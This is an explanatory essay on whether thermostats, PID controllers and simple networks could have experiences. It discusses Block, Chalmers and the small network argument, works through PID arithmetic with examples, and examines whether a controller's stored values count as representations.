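# Whether simple feedback controllers and ordinary computers count as conscious

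## The argument and the terms it uses

A feedback controller measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a target, and acts to reduce the difference. A wall thermostat is a familiar example. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, common in ovens, heating systems and industrial plants, is more capable. It sets its output from the present error (the target, or set-point, minus the measured value), the error accumulated so far, and the error's rate of change. In an oven, the heat it supplies therefore depends on a small record of past errors as well as the present temperature.

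If having an experience required only representing something and remembering it, the controller on an oven would seem to have experiences. Most people find that absurd and conclude that the theory is wrong or incomplete. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued this way for decades, mostly about thermostats and very small neural networks. The PID version applies the same argument to a controller that has a real memory.

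### The terms

Phenomenal consciousness, or experience, means that there is something it is like to be a system or to be in a given state. For example, a person lying in a hot bath feels its warmth, while the bath presumably feels nothing. Experience doesn't require intelligence or self-awareness, since the person can feel the warmth while half asleep and thinking about nothing.

Qualia are the felt qualities of experiences. The computer scientist Drew McDermott explains them with the example of colour. Red things look one way to people, and green things look another. It is easy to build a computer that sorts red things from green ones, but at first glance neither colour would look any way to the computer. The dispute over controllers is about whether anything more than sorting goes on in them.

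A representation is a state that stands for something and so can be correct or incorrect. For example, a fuel gauge's reading represents the amount of fuel in the tank, and it is incorrect if it shows half full when the tank is empty. A dent in the tank is not a representation because it doesn't stand for anything.

Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, regardless of what they are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately crude account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. On that account, anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether it is a person or a silicon Martian.

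The last distinction is between necessary and sufficient conditions. Flour is necessary for a loaf of bread but not sufficient, since a bag of flour is not a loaf. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) applies this distinction to thermostats. Conant and Ashby's Good Regulator Theorem of 1970 links effective regulation to having a model of the thing regulated, and some writers have relied on it in discussing consciousness. But the theorem gives a necessary condition for regulating well, not a sufficient condition for consciousness. A thermostat models room temperature in the relevant sense, and the paper adds that nobody concludes it is conscious, which is slightly too strong, as the history below shows. Someone who holds merely that experience requires representation is not committed to calling an oven conscious, because that would follow only if representation were sufficient for experience.

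### The argument in steps

1. If a system represents something and remembers it, the system has experiences.
2. A PID controller represents something (the temperature, or its distance from the set-point) and remembers it.
3. So a PID controller has experiences.
4. A PID controller has no experiences.
5. So step 1 is false: representation with memory does not suffice for experience.

The argument is valid. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 and contradicts step 4, so at least one of steps 1, 2 and 4 must be false. The argument's conclusion is that step 1 is false, but rejecting step 2 or step 4 instead would also remove the contradiction.

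Step 1 is cruder than most published theories, though some come close to it. The philosophers O'Brien and Opie proposed that experience consists in the explicit representation of information in networks of neurons, where many connected units jointly encode it. Their restriction to neurons excludes the oven. Schubert (2025) challenges the premise with thought experiments about people who respond intelligently to sights and sounds but lack the sensations. He argues that symbolic contents in working memory would in principle be enough to produce the responses. If that is right, representation and memory can both be present without qualia.

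There are five ways to respond.

One could deny that the controller represents anything. The device stores numbers, but perhaps they stand for nothing, or stand for a temperature only to the engineer who reads them. If so, step 2 fails without affecting step 1. The Stanford entry allows that the internal states of simple machines can count as representations, and notes that exactly what they represent is still disputed.

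One reply grants that step 1 is false and tries to repair it by adding a condition. *Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) identifies the good or bad feel of experience with error measured against a goal, but requires that the error serve learning. A thermostat measures error when it compares the temperature with its set-point, but it doesn't learn, because its designer fixed its responses in advance. On Berg's account, it therefore feels nothing.

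Simple feedback controllers and ordinary computers may lack consciousness because of the kind of physical system they are, in which case no amount of further processing would make them conscious. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

One response is to **accept the conclusion**, which makes step 4 false for at least some simple devices. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) counts small networks as conscious if they have the functional organisation it describes, however little they can represent or do. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) excludes the conventional thermostat but would grant minimal experience to an engineered controller that met the paper's conditions. It rejects adding a complexity threshold solely to exclude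 simple adaptive systems.

The question may have no definite answer, because "has experiences" might be vague in the way that "is bald" is, and a simple feedback controller might be a borderline case. Albantakis (2025) rejects this view in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. She grants that one system's experience may be far richer than another's, but holds that either it feels like something to be a given system or it does not.

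Step 4 is usually assumed without argument. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) presents a framework for scoring systems on 37 indicators of consciousness and uses a thermostat as the standard negative case. It credits the thermostat with two indicators, both charitably, and gives it a final probability of 0.000. The paper treats this result as a sign that the framework works. That reasoning already assumes the thermostat is not conscious, so the score cannot be independent evidence that it isn't.

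### Block's charge of liberalism

*Troubles with Functionalism* (Ned Block, 1978) gave the standard form of the worry that a theory of mind might ascribe mental properties too widely. Block calls a theory liberal if it ascribes mental properties to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies mental properties to things that have them. Functionalists had accused the rival view, that pain is a particular brain state, of chauvinism because it denies pain to any creature without a brain. Block replied that functionalism is liberal, and that any version strict enough to avoid liberalism is chauvinist.

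Block's smallest example is a vending machine with two internal states that sells a Coke for ten cents. In the first state, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine into the second state. In the second, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. A crude functionalist could call the first state "wanting a dime" and the second "wanting a nickel". Block acknowledges that no functionalist would say a Coke machine wants anything, and that the actual theory makes the analogous claim about a vastly larger table of states. But the second state is a memory, because it records that somebody has already put in five cents and changes what the machine does next, so the form of the theory fits a machine with a single bit of storage.

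A second example comes closer to the PID argument. It starts with a toy theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functional definition must drop the words "pain" and "worry" and keep only the causal pattern. This leaves a state that skin damage causes, and that causes both an "ouch" and a further state, which wrinkles the brow. Block points out that a simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recording could meet this definition and feel no pain. The natural answer, another form of the "add a condition" reply, is that the toy theory was too thin and a better one would be harder to satisfy.

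In a famous example at the other extreme, Block imagines a billion people in China, each with a two-way radio and one small rule to follow, who together run an artificial body for an hour. Satellites display the system's current state to everyone. Together they are organised as a human mind is, so functionalism implies that the system has a human being's mental states. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be that system.

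Functionalists have resisted this argument. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland tried to show that an adequate simulation of a mind would take at least 10^30,000,000 participants, more than anyone can comprehend. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) holds that a strange system should be ruled out only if it lacks the right working causal structure. Neither reply helps much with the oven, because its PID controller is small, familiar and completely understood by engineers. Nobody has to picture an astronomical crowd to think about it, and nobody distrusts it for being exotic.

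Functionalism alone does not imply step 1, either. Functionalism is the view that some functional role makes a state conscious, and it leaves open which role that is. A functionalist can reject "representation with memory" as a bad first guess and look for a more demanding role. Block warns that a condition strict enough to exclude the oven may also exclude some animal that has experiences.

Block was also more careful with intuitions than his reputation suggests. He says that no physical mechanism looks like a plausible seat of qualia, and that a brain looks least plausible of all. We overrule our doubts about brains because we know that we have both brains and qualia. We have no comparable knowledge about crowds with radios, or about controllers. His case depends on the rule that we should not accept a doctrine if it has an absurd consequence with no independent support, nobody can explain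 the absurdity away, and there was no good reason to believe the doctrine to begin with. All three conditions have to hold, so a defender of step 1 who had good evidence for it could follow Block's rule and keep the premise, along with its consequence for the oven.

### Chalmers and the thermostat

In 1994 the philosopher David Chalmers pushed the same worry in the opposite direction. Dan Lloyd's paper "What is it Like to Be a Net?" had tried to reduce the processing behind conscious experience to something as simple as a connectionist network, which is made of simple units joined by weighted connections. One of his examples was NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to pronounce English text. In his reply, *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asks why anyone should stop there and not ask what it is like to be a thermostat. On his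 web page of *very old papers* he recalls that most people at the time thought he was joking.

Chalmers tests the thermostat against Lloyd's own requirements. Like NETtalk, the thermostat takes an input, quickly transforms it in a nonlinear way and gives an output. Lloyd wanted a system that we can interpret as modelling the world, and a thermostat is easy to interpret as representing temperature. Lloyd also wanted a structural similarity between the world for the system and the world for us. NETtalk captures important distinctions among English speech sounds, and the thermostat captures the distinction between hot and cold.

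The thermostat fails only one requirement, distributed representation, in which the same units carry several pieces of information at once. Chalmers answers that a "superthermostat" with two units would probably meet it. He adds that the requirement seems inessential, because one can imagine a badly injured creature that has lost every distinction except hot and cold and still feels those two.

Is there some other condition that would keep the thermostat out? Chalmers tries three.

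The traditional criterion is reportability, which counts a state as conscious only if the system can report it. He thinks this is far too strong, because dogs and cats cannot report anything, yet it seems reasonable to suppose that they have experiences.

Introspection is a weaker requirement. The system must think about the content of the experience, or at least be able to. Chalmers answers that people seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about those experiences, and that a dog might see perfectly well without any concept for monitoring its own seeing. He takes introspection to be a mark of reflective consciousness, which involves thinking about one's own mind, and not of experience as such. But he defends the introspection requirement against one of Lloyd's objections, that it leads to an infinite regress. The regress stops because a thought about a mental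 state can make that state conscious without being conscious itself.

Another possible answer is that simple controllers lack the complexity that experience requires. Chalmers says that this answer "simply slides over the problem". Complexity never matters in itself. Life requires it only because adaptation and reproduction do. If experience also requires complexity, it must be because complexity makes some further functional property possible, and nobody has identified that property.

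With all three gone, he sees little to stop us from attributing consciousness to dogs, then mice, then flies, and then even simpler things. The most essential feature of the processes behind human colour vision seems to be that they make certain discriminations and make the results available for controlling behaviour. A very simple system can do that. A PID controller plainly does something similar, since its discriminations are used only for control.

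Chalmers claims only that it seems "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat, and his caution is justified. Two of the three rejections depend on judgements about dogs, cats and the edges of vision. These are intuitions about which systems have experience, the same sort of evidence as the conviction that thermostats have none, so anyone who trusts the first group and dismisses the second needs to explain why. The failure of three candidates does not show that every candidate will fail, but it does show that the obvious ones are worse than they look, which is a problem for anyone who assumed that excluding the thermostat would be easy.

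The commentary ends by discussing Lloyd's concession, made almost as an aside, that NETtalk has no experience and is only a model of it. Chalmers finds that harder to believe than the claim that NETtalk is conscious, because a model has to explain what it models. These networks may explain how a system makes distinctions and uses them to guide behaviour, but they do not explain why any of this processing comes with experience. A larger model would explain more abilities, but to Chalmers an explanation of abilities is "simply the wrong sort of thing" to explain experience. He thinks the simplicity of the small models is useful because it exposes a gap that a large model would also have.

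Chalmers's point about complex models concerns why processing gives rise to experience at all. It does not settle which systems have experience. Experience might still begin only at some level of organisation far above the thermostat, even if nobody could say why it begins there. Chalmers later proposed a view, in 1996, that ties experience to information and takes the thermostat even more seriously as a candidate for experience.

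### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) make an argument similar to Chalmers's about the scientific theories of the time. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, they claim that for each of these models of consciousness there is a very small neural network that meets the model's conditions and is not conscious, and they give the sizes of these networks.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Smallest network that has it | Neurons |
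|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (mutual) connections | Two neurons, each connected to the other | 2 |
| A closed loop of perception and action | A thermostat: a sensory neuron feeding an output neuron that works the heater switch | 2 |
| Synchronised or oscillating firing | Three interconnected neurons firing together | 3 |
| Resonant states, which feedback holds stable for a few hundred milliseconds | Three competing neurons, three input neurons and one that controls vigilance | 7 |
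| High complexity on Tononi and Edelman's 1998 measure | Three weakly linked clusters of three neurons | 9 |

The thermostat's network is purely feedforward because signals run from the sensor to the switch and never back. The feedback loop closes outside the network, when the heater warms the air around the sensor.

The nine-neuron case takes the most ingenuity. Tononi and Edelman looked for a cluster of neurons that interact strongly with one another, connect only loosely to the rest of the network, and have a rich repertoire of internal states. The nine neurons form three clusters, and the links between clusters can be made as weak as one likes to meet the loose-connection condition. To provide the rich repertoire, Herzog and colleagues let each neuron take any of 2^p states, described by p binary digits. The three neurons in a cluster settle the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds,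 the second in 50, and the p-th in 200/2^p. The total is 200 × (1 − 1/2^p) milliseconds, so a cluster can settle all p digits in under 200 milliseconds, however large p is.

Real neurons could not do this for long, because the tenth vote would have to finish in about 0.2 milliseconds, which is shorter than a nerve impulse. But the construction does show that the measure permits such a network, which is all it has to show.

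Herzog and colleagues argue that size alone does not explain why brains are conscious. They imagine a line of neurons, each connected only to its left and right neighbours. Even if the line contained 10^10 neurons, there would be no obvious reason to think it better able to produce consciousness than a line of three, so size matters only if the wiring makes use of it. Requiring attention would not rule out small networks either, because a small second group of neurons can provide it by supplying one extra input. Nor is cognition enough for consciousness, since a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2 and is presumably not conscious.

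Herzog and colleagues still think that recurrence, attention and complexity are often necessary for consciousness, but that each is only one part of a sufficient condition whose other parts are missing. They ask which kind of connectivity, or what exact degree of complexity on which measure, would be sufficient, and why. They offered the argument as a benchmark for future models, and later authors have used it to test theories.

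Their case has the same weakness as step 4. The counts establish that a tiny network can meet each condition, but the paper barely argues for the separate claim that such a network is not conscious. It describes these as networks to which one "would not like to assign consciousness". Albantakis argues that any theory that states sufficient conditions will have some simplest system that meets them, so finding one does not in itself count against the theory. She considers it unscientific to add a minimum size or a complexity threshold merely to avoid an uncomfortable result, with no gain in explanation. The alternative is to accept that the simplest system is minimally conscious.

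Herzog and colleagues raise one objection to accepting that very small networks are conscious, and it does not depend on how absurd the idea sounds. Connecting two separate networks of three neurons, each with its own faint consciousness, might produce one consciousness, leave two, or create a new one for every group of neurons that meets the condition. Anyone who thinks such small networks are conscious has to say which, and explain why people seem to themselves to have only one consciousness when a human brain contains an enormous number of recurrent pairs.

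## What a PID controller computes and remembers

The PID version of the argument depends on the controller having a memory. It has a very small one, and the arithmetic is short enough to work through by hand. PID controllers are also extremely common. Åström and Hägglund (2019) guess that people install billions of control loops a year, so if these controllers have experiences, an enormous number of devices do.

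### The control law

In a heated room, for example, a sensor measures the air temperature. The controller subtracts the reading from the set-point to get the error, then uses the error to compute an output, here a percentage of full heater power. The heater warms the room (the plant), and a moment later the sensor takes another reading. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) lay out this loop step by step in time in *When does a control system compute?*. The room's temperature keeps changing while the controller calculates, so each output responds to a slightly outdated reading.

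The rule for computing the output is

u = Kp·e + Ki·Σe·Δt + Kd·Δe/Δt

where u is the output, e is the present error and Δt is the time between readings. Σe is the total of all the errors so far, and Δe is the change in the error since the last reading. An engineer chooses the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd, which set how much each term counts.

The proportional term, Kp·e, gives more heat the colder the room is. On its own it leaves the room too cold. When the error is zero, this term is also zero, so the heater switches off and the room cools until the error is large enough to keep some heat coming. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, holding the room at 20 °C takes 25% power, and Kp is 10. The room then settles at about 17.8 °C. A higher gain narrows the gap up to a point. In an example from *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), raising the gain from 1 to 5 cuts the remaining error from 50%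 of the requested change to 17%, but at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

The integral term, Ki·Σe·Δt, removes the gap. If the error stayed at a nonzero value, the total would keep growing and the output would keep changing, so the system would not have settled. Therefore, if the system settles, its error is zero. Åström and Murray note that this proof needs no detailed knowledge of the process, which is why the same simple controller works on so many different machines. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, engineers originally closed the gap by adding a constant to the output, which had to be adjusted by hand until the integral term automated the adjustment.

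The derivative term, Kd·Δe/Δt, responds to how fast the error is changing. If the room is warming quickly, this term lowers the heater's output before the temperature reaches the set-point, which reduces overshoot.

### A worked example

Suppose the set-point is 20 °C and the controller takes a reading every minute, with Kp = 10, Ki = 1 and Kd = 5. The first minute has no derivative term because there is no earlier error to compare with. The example uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, so the room warms faster than a real one would.

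| Minute | Reading | Error | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 °C | 3 | 30 | 3 | none | 33% |
| 2 | 18 °C | 2 | 20 | 5 | −5 | 20% |
| 3 | 19 °C | 1 | 10 | 6 | −5 | 11% |

Now let the room start too warm and cool down to the same final temperature.

| Minute | Reading | Error | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
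| 1 | 21 °C | −1 | −10 | −1 | none | −11 (heater off) |
| 2 | 20 °C | 0 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 4% |
| 3 | 19 °C | 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15% |

In the third minute both rooms are at 19 °C, but one gets 11% power and the other 15%. The proportional term is 10 for both, so the difference comes entirely from their earlier temperatures. The room that had been colder gets less heat because it is already warming up.

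Åström and Murray show that the proportional and derivative terms together equal Kp times a forecast of the error, made by extending its present trend in a straight line. The forecast is for a time Kd/Kp ahead, which is half a minute here. In the first room the error is 1 and falling by 1 a minute, so the forecast is 0.5 and the two terms come to 5. The integral term adds 6, for an output of 11. In the second room the error is 1 and rising by 1 a minute, so the forecast is 1.5 and the two terms come to 15. The integral term adds nothing, so the output is also 15. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022) treats PID control, under restrictive assumptions, as a special case of a theory that the brain works by predicting its input. The controller here predicts only by extending a straight line through two points.

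Many controllers leave the derivative term out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4% of the controllers had only the proportional and integral terms and 3.7% had all three. The derivative term does help in temperature control, for example, because temperature sensors produce little noise.

An on-off thermostat does much less than a PID controller. Horsman and colleagues describe an old kind in which a coil made of two bonded metals bends as the temperature changes. When the room gets cold enough, the end of the coil touches a contact and the heater comes on. If there is only one switching temperature, the present temperature alone determines whether the heater is on, and the thermostat stores nothing.

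Such a thermostat would keep switching on and off around its set temperature, so engineers usually give it two switching temperatures. In a teaching example from *Embedded Systems Design and Modeling*, the heater comes on when the room falls below 18 °C and goes off when it rises above 22 °C. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature crossed last, so the thermostat has one bit of memory, as much as Block's Coke machine.

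### How little the controller keeps

Lecture slides from the University of Pavia define the state of a system as an encoding of everything in its past that affects how it reacts to present or future inputs. For the controller in the example, the state is two numbers, the running sum of the errors and the last error. The set-point and the gains are also in memory, but they are constants and don't depend on what has happened in the room.

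Errors of 3, 2 and 1 leave a sum of 6 and a last error of 1. Errors of 2, 3 and 1 leave the same two numbers. The outputs in the third minute differ (11% and 6%) because the controller still has the second error to compare with the third. It then overwrites the second error with the third, which erases the difference. If the next reading is 19.5 °C, the output is 9% in either case, and the same readings from then on will produce the same outputs. The two rooms received different amounts of heat, so they may not reach the same next reading, but any remaining trace of the difference is in the air and the walls.

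Very many error histories leave the controller with the same stored values. An error of 5 followed by an error of 1 also leaves a sum of 6 and a last error of 1, and so could a week of readings. The controller does not store how long it has been running.

Practical versions are slightly more complicated. The program that Åström and Murray print keeps three values: the integral term, the last reading and a smoothed rate of change. They note that it could keep one fewer, but the code would be harder to read. The smoothing carries a fraction of the old rate forward at each step, so in this version the two histories would leave a small difference that fades over the following readings. Between reading the sensor and setting the output, the program does four multiplications, four additions and a check that the result is within the heater's range. An analogue circuit can do all this without a computer,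 storing the integral as charge on a capacitor.

In *PID Control*, Åström and Hägglund (2020) work out a case in which each step adds only about a hundred-thousandth of the error to the integral. If the error has three digits, the integral needs eight, or 28 bits, because rounding would otherwise wipe out the additions. Storing the last error, also to three digits, takes about 10 more bits, so the controller needs about 38 bits of memory in total. Storing one hour's errors, taken once a minute, would need about 600 bits.

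The running sum comes to track the room's heat loss, though whether it represents heat loss is a further question. Suppose again that holding the room at 20 °C takes 25% power. Once the room has settled there, the error stays at zero, so the proportional and derivative terms are zero and the integral term must supply all 25%. With Ki = 1, the sum must be 25. If the weather turns colder and holding 20 °C takes 40% power, the room drifts below the set-point and the sum grows until it reaches 40. The sum also depends on the gain the engineer chooses, since with Ki = 2 a sum of 12.5 would supply the original 25%.

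The relation no longer holds when the heater reaches its limit. Suppose the sum is at 25 and someone leaves a window open, and the room stays 5 degrees too cold for half an hour with the heater at full power. The sum grows by 150, to 175, although the heater cannot give more than 100%. After someone shuts the window and the room returns to 20 °C, the sum is still at least 175 and the heater stays at full power. The sum falls only while the room is too warm, and returning to 25 takes the equivalent of at least two and a half hours at one degree too warm.

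Engineers call this windup. Åström and Murray simulate it in a car's cruise control on a hill so steep that the throttle reaches its limit. The car gets back to its target speed 20 seconds after the hill begins, overshoots because the accumulated error is still holding the throttle open, and takes another 15 seconds to settle. The usual fix is to take the difference between the computed output and what the throttle or heater can deliver, and feed it back into the sum. The stored number is then no longer a simple total of past errors.

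### The two loops

There are two feedback loops here, and the difference between them matters for any theory on which consciousness requires feedback.

The outer loop runs from the sensor to the controller, the heater, the room and back to the sensor. An on-off thermostat also has this loop. Much of the loop lies outside the controller, and unplugging the heater breaks it.

In the inner loop, which is inside the controller, each step adds the present error times Δt to the old sum, so each value of the sum helps cause the next. This loop keeps running with the heater unplugged. If the room stays at 18 °C, the sum still rises by 2 every minute. The two-neuron thermostat that Herzog and colleagues described has no such loop.

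In older controllers, the inner loop was a physical path. Åström and Murray describe a design called automatic reset, in which the controller smooths its own output and adds the result back in. This is algebraically equivalent to a proportional term plus an integral term, and it was easier to build than a device that adds up errors directly.

Either loop can exist without the other. A controller with only a proportional term has just the outer loop. A household electricity meter has an inner loop, since each new total is the old total plus the latest consumption, but it controls nothing. The last error is not itself part of either loop, because the controller uses it once and then overwrites it.

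### What the controller lacks

The controller does not learn. Its gains stay where the engineer set them, so after ten years it responds to a given reading and given stored values exactly as it did on its first day. Integral action adjusts the output to changing disturbances by changing a stored value, not the rule for using that value, though Åström and Hägglund mention that people sometimes call it "adaptive" because of this adjustment. Automatic tuning, which many commercial controllers offer, is a better candidate for learning. When someone presses a button, the controller switches the heater back and forth between two levels, measures the size and period of the resulting temperature swings, and calculates new gains from them. This changes the rule, but it is a separate procedure, and ordinary PID control with fixed gains resumes when it ends.

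The controller also cannot recall any single event. After the first three readings in the example, it holds only the numbers 6 and 1, and no one could recover the 17 °C reading from them. An engineer could add a log of every reading, but the PID law would not use it.

The controller gets its goal, the set-point, from a person turning a dial or, in a large plant, from a higher-level controller. Horsman and colleagues treat changing the set-point as a separate operation from control. The PID law does not compare possible targets, so the controller would regulate the room to 35 °C just as it would to 20 °C.

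The controller also has no record of itself, such as a stored value representing the fact that it is taking measurements or that its last correction was too large. With automatic reset, it does store a smoothed version of its own output, but that number only feeds into the next output, and no other part of the device uses it as information about the controller. In the open-window case, a controller without protection against windup keeps adding to its sum for half an hour and stores nothing to indicate that the additions no longer affect the heat.

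## Whether the controller's stored values represent anything

Step 2 of the argument is the claim that a PID controller represents something and remembers it. The controller does have a memory, since it stores the running sum of its errors and the last error. It is harder to settle whether those numbers represent anything, because philosophers disagree about what representation requires.

### Four standards for representation

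The philosopher Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, brings together four standards that philosophers have used.

The weakest requirement for representation is carrying information. A state carries information about something if the two reliably vary together, usually because one causes the other. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, so its height carries information about temperature. Fred Dretske built his account of representation, and later one of experience, on this idea. Most theorists, including Dretske, think carrying information isn't enough for representation. A tree's rings vary with its age, for example, but they are only a natural sign of it.

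A stricter standard requires the state to have the function of carrying the information. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there, through natural selection or people's choices. Thermometers meet this standard because people make them to show the temperature, but tree rings do not, because they aren't there to record the tree's age.

A representation must also be able to be wrong. A state misrepresents when it exists to carry certain information and fails to do so. If a tree grows no ring in a bad year, a forester may misjudge its age, but the missing ring isn't a misrepresentation because tree rings don't exist to record age.

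Finally, something must use the state as a stand-in. Under the computer scientist Allen Newell's definition, X designates Y for a process P if P's behaviour depends on Y when P takes X as input. P can then use X in place of Y.

Bechtel gives the most weight to use and function, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Suppose people install an alarm to detect radiation leaks, but no leak ever occurs and every ring is a false alarm. Its ringing has never varied with leaks, yet each ring still represents a leak, because people installed the alarm for that purpose and respond to it accordingly.

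Here is how the controller's two main numbers do.

| Standard | Present error | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information | About how far the room is from the set-point | About the room's heat loss, once the room has settled |
| Has the function of carrying it | Yes, engineers fit the sensor for this | Disputable |
| Can be wrong | Yes, if something warms the sensor | Yes, if it has the function |
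| Something uses it as a stand-in | The output calculation | The output calculation |

A lamp next to the sensor can make the controller compute the wrong error. Suppose the set-point is 20 °C and the lamp keeps the sensor 3 degrees warmer than the room. When the room is at 17 °C, the sensor reads 20 °C and the controller computes an error of zero, although the room is 3 degrees too cold.

One could object that the number is correct because it is about the sensor's temperature, not the room's. In normal conditions both descriptions fit equally well, and the controller's arithmetic is the same on either one. The same problem arises in biology. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found in 1959 that certain cells in a frog's retina fire faster when a small, blob-like shape moves across their field. These cells could be said to represent either bugs or small moving blobs. Bechtel says bugs, because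 the frog responds to the firing in a way that suits catching bugs. By the same reasoning, the controller's error is about the room, because people buy thermostats to heat rooms. But this answer depends on facts outside the controller. A physically identical device that came together by accident would have no such function, so on this account its numbers would represent nothing.

The running sum is a harder case because it is a total of past errors, but the controller uses it only to set the present output, by multiplying it by a gain and adding the result. If a representation is about whatever its user needs it to be about, the sum is about how much heat the room needs now. On this view, having a memory doesn't mean that the controller represents its past.

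Even the claim that the integral term represents heat loss is open to doubt. Engineers needed the term to supply the missing heat, whether or not it carried information about heat loss. The counterweight in a sash window matches the window's weight, but nobody thinks it represents that weight. Someone who denies that the integral term represents anything can say that it matches the heat loss in the same way, except that it adjusts itself.

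In the earlier example, it was 0 °C outside and holding the room at 20 °C took 25% power, so holding it at 17 °C takes 21.25%. With the lamp on and Ki at 1, the sum settles at 21.25. This value is correct if the sum represents the heat the room is now losing, but wrong if it represents the heat needed to hold the set-point. There is no engineering reason to prefer either reading, because the two amounts are the same in normal operation.

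### The Watt governor

The best-known dispute about whether a controller represents anything concerns James Watt's steam engine governor. To keep an engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed as its load changed, Watt attached a vertical spindle to the flywheel, with two hinged arms that carried metal balls. When the wheel speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the wheel slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. This is proportional control, so the governor has the outer feedback loop of a PID controller but keeps no running sum of past errors.

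In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder used the governor to argue that minds might not work like computers. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. He argued that the real governor does the same job without the representations that the imaginary one uses. He called it misleading to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, and gave four reasons.

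Van Gelder first asked whether describing a system as having representations helps to explain it, which he considered a useful test. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that these explanations rely on the idea without using the word. The valve cannot respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt added the spindle and arms to convert the speed into a form the valve could use. Anyone explaining the governor to a puzzled student would start by pointing out that the arms register the speed.

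Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed is not enough for one to represent the other. Bechtel agrees, but argues that the two are more than correlated here because the valve uses the angle.

Van Gelder next argued that the angle of the arms doesn't even correlate properly with the engine's speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing, which is when the governor needs to act. Bechtel thinks this shows only that the arms are often slightly wrong, and a representation can be wrong. Causes take time to produce their effects, so if a lag ruled out representation, it would rule out most states that people regard as representations.

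Van Gelder considered his deepest argument to be that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no reason why a stand-in cannot affect the thing it stands in for. Driving by a speedometer supports his view. When a driver watches the needle and adjusts the pedal to hold a steady 50, the reading affects the speed and the speed affects the reading, but the needle still represents the speed.

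I think Bechtel has the stronger argument in this exchange, except perhaps on the first point. Describing the governor's arms as representing something helps explain why Watt put them there. It doesn't help predict how they will move, because equations can describe the governor's whole motion without mentioning representation.

Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, suggests that people resist calling the angle of the arms a representation because the arms physically push the valve shut, so it is natural to see a force at work and no information. He proposes that a part is a representation if we can separate its informational content from the way the machine embodies it. Watt could have passed the speed to the valve in many other ways, so the arms qualify. A PID controller qualifies more easily, because the same running sum can be stored as charge on a capacitor or digits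 in a memory chip, neither of which pushes anything.

A further problem with using van Gelder's argument to reject step 2 is that a digital PID controller goes through very nearly the same steps as his computational governor, his example of a device that does have representations. His argument could at most exempt older mechanical and pneumatic controllers, so step 2 would be true of a new oven and false of an old one that follows the same control law.

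Hutson also thinks that representation becomes necessary when a system has to deal with states it can't immediately detect. The governor doesn't have to do this, but the PID controller does to a small extent. It has no outdoor sensor, yet when the weather turns cold its running sum rises to the value that the weather requires. By this test the sum is a better candidate for a representation than the error, which tracks something the sensor already measures. However, Hutson notes that Randall Beer, who builds simple simulated agents, accepts that any agent that isn't purely reactive needs internal states but doesn't assume that those states are representations.

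### Whether the controller computes

Horsman and colleagues consider the governor from the perspective of computer science, asking when a physical system computes. They reject the idea that every physical system does, since that would make the word "compute" useless. In their theory, a system computes when something uses it to find the result of an abstract process. For example, a person uses an electronic adder to add the binary numbers 01 and 10.

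This requires three things. First, a relation must link physical states to abstract ones. For example, a switch could count as 0 when up and 1 when down, or the reverse. Second, the physical result must match the abstract result closely enough. Third, there must be a "representational entity" whose problem the system solves.

They find all three in every control system they examine. In an old thermostat with a coil made of two metals, the position of the coil's free end corresponds to the temperature, and the position of the contact corresponds to the set-point. Whether the two touch corresponds to a 1 or a 0, which turns the heater on or off. In Watt's governor, the height of a sliding collar corresponds to the engine's speed. Each device computes the difference between the actual and desired states. A toaster with a timer doesn't compute in this sense while toasting, because it never compares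 the toast with anything.

Horsman and colleagues conclude that van Gelder was right that the governor isn't a computer but wrong that it doesn't compute. People use a computer to get an abstract answer, but they use a governor to keep an engine steady, and computation is only one part of how it does that.

The weak point for the present purpose is the representational entity, or user. Horsman and colleagues identify it with the plant, so a heated room is the user of its thermostat. But a room has no problem to solve, and they acknowledge that the plant is a proxy for the engineer who designed the system. If so, the representation belongs primarily to the engineer, and the controller has it only as a map or a printed page does. They don't think the user must be human or conscious, and they have argued elsewhere that a bacterium can be its own representational entity. A thermostat, though,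 seems to have nothing comparable.

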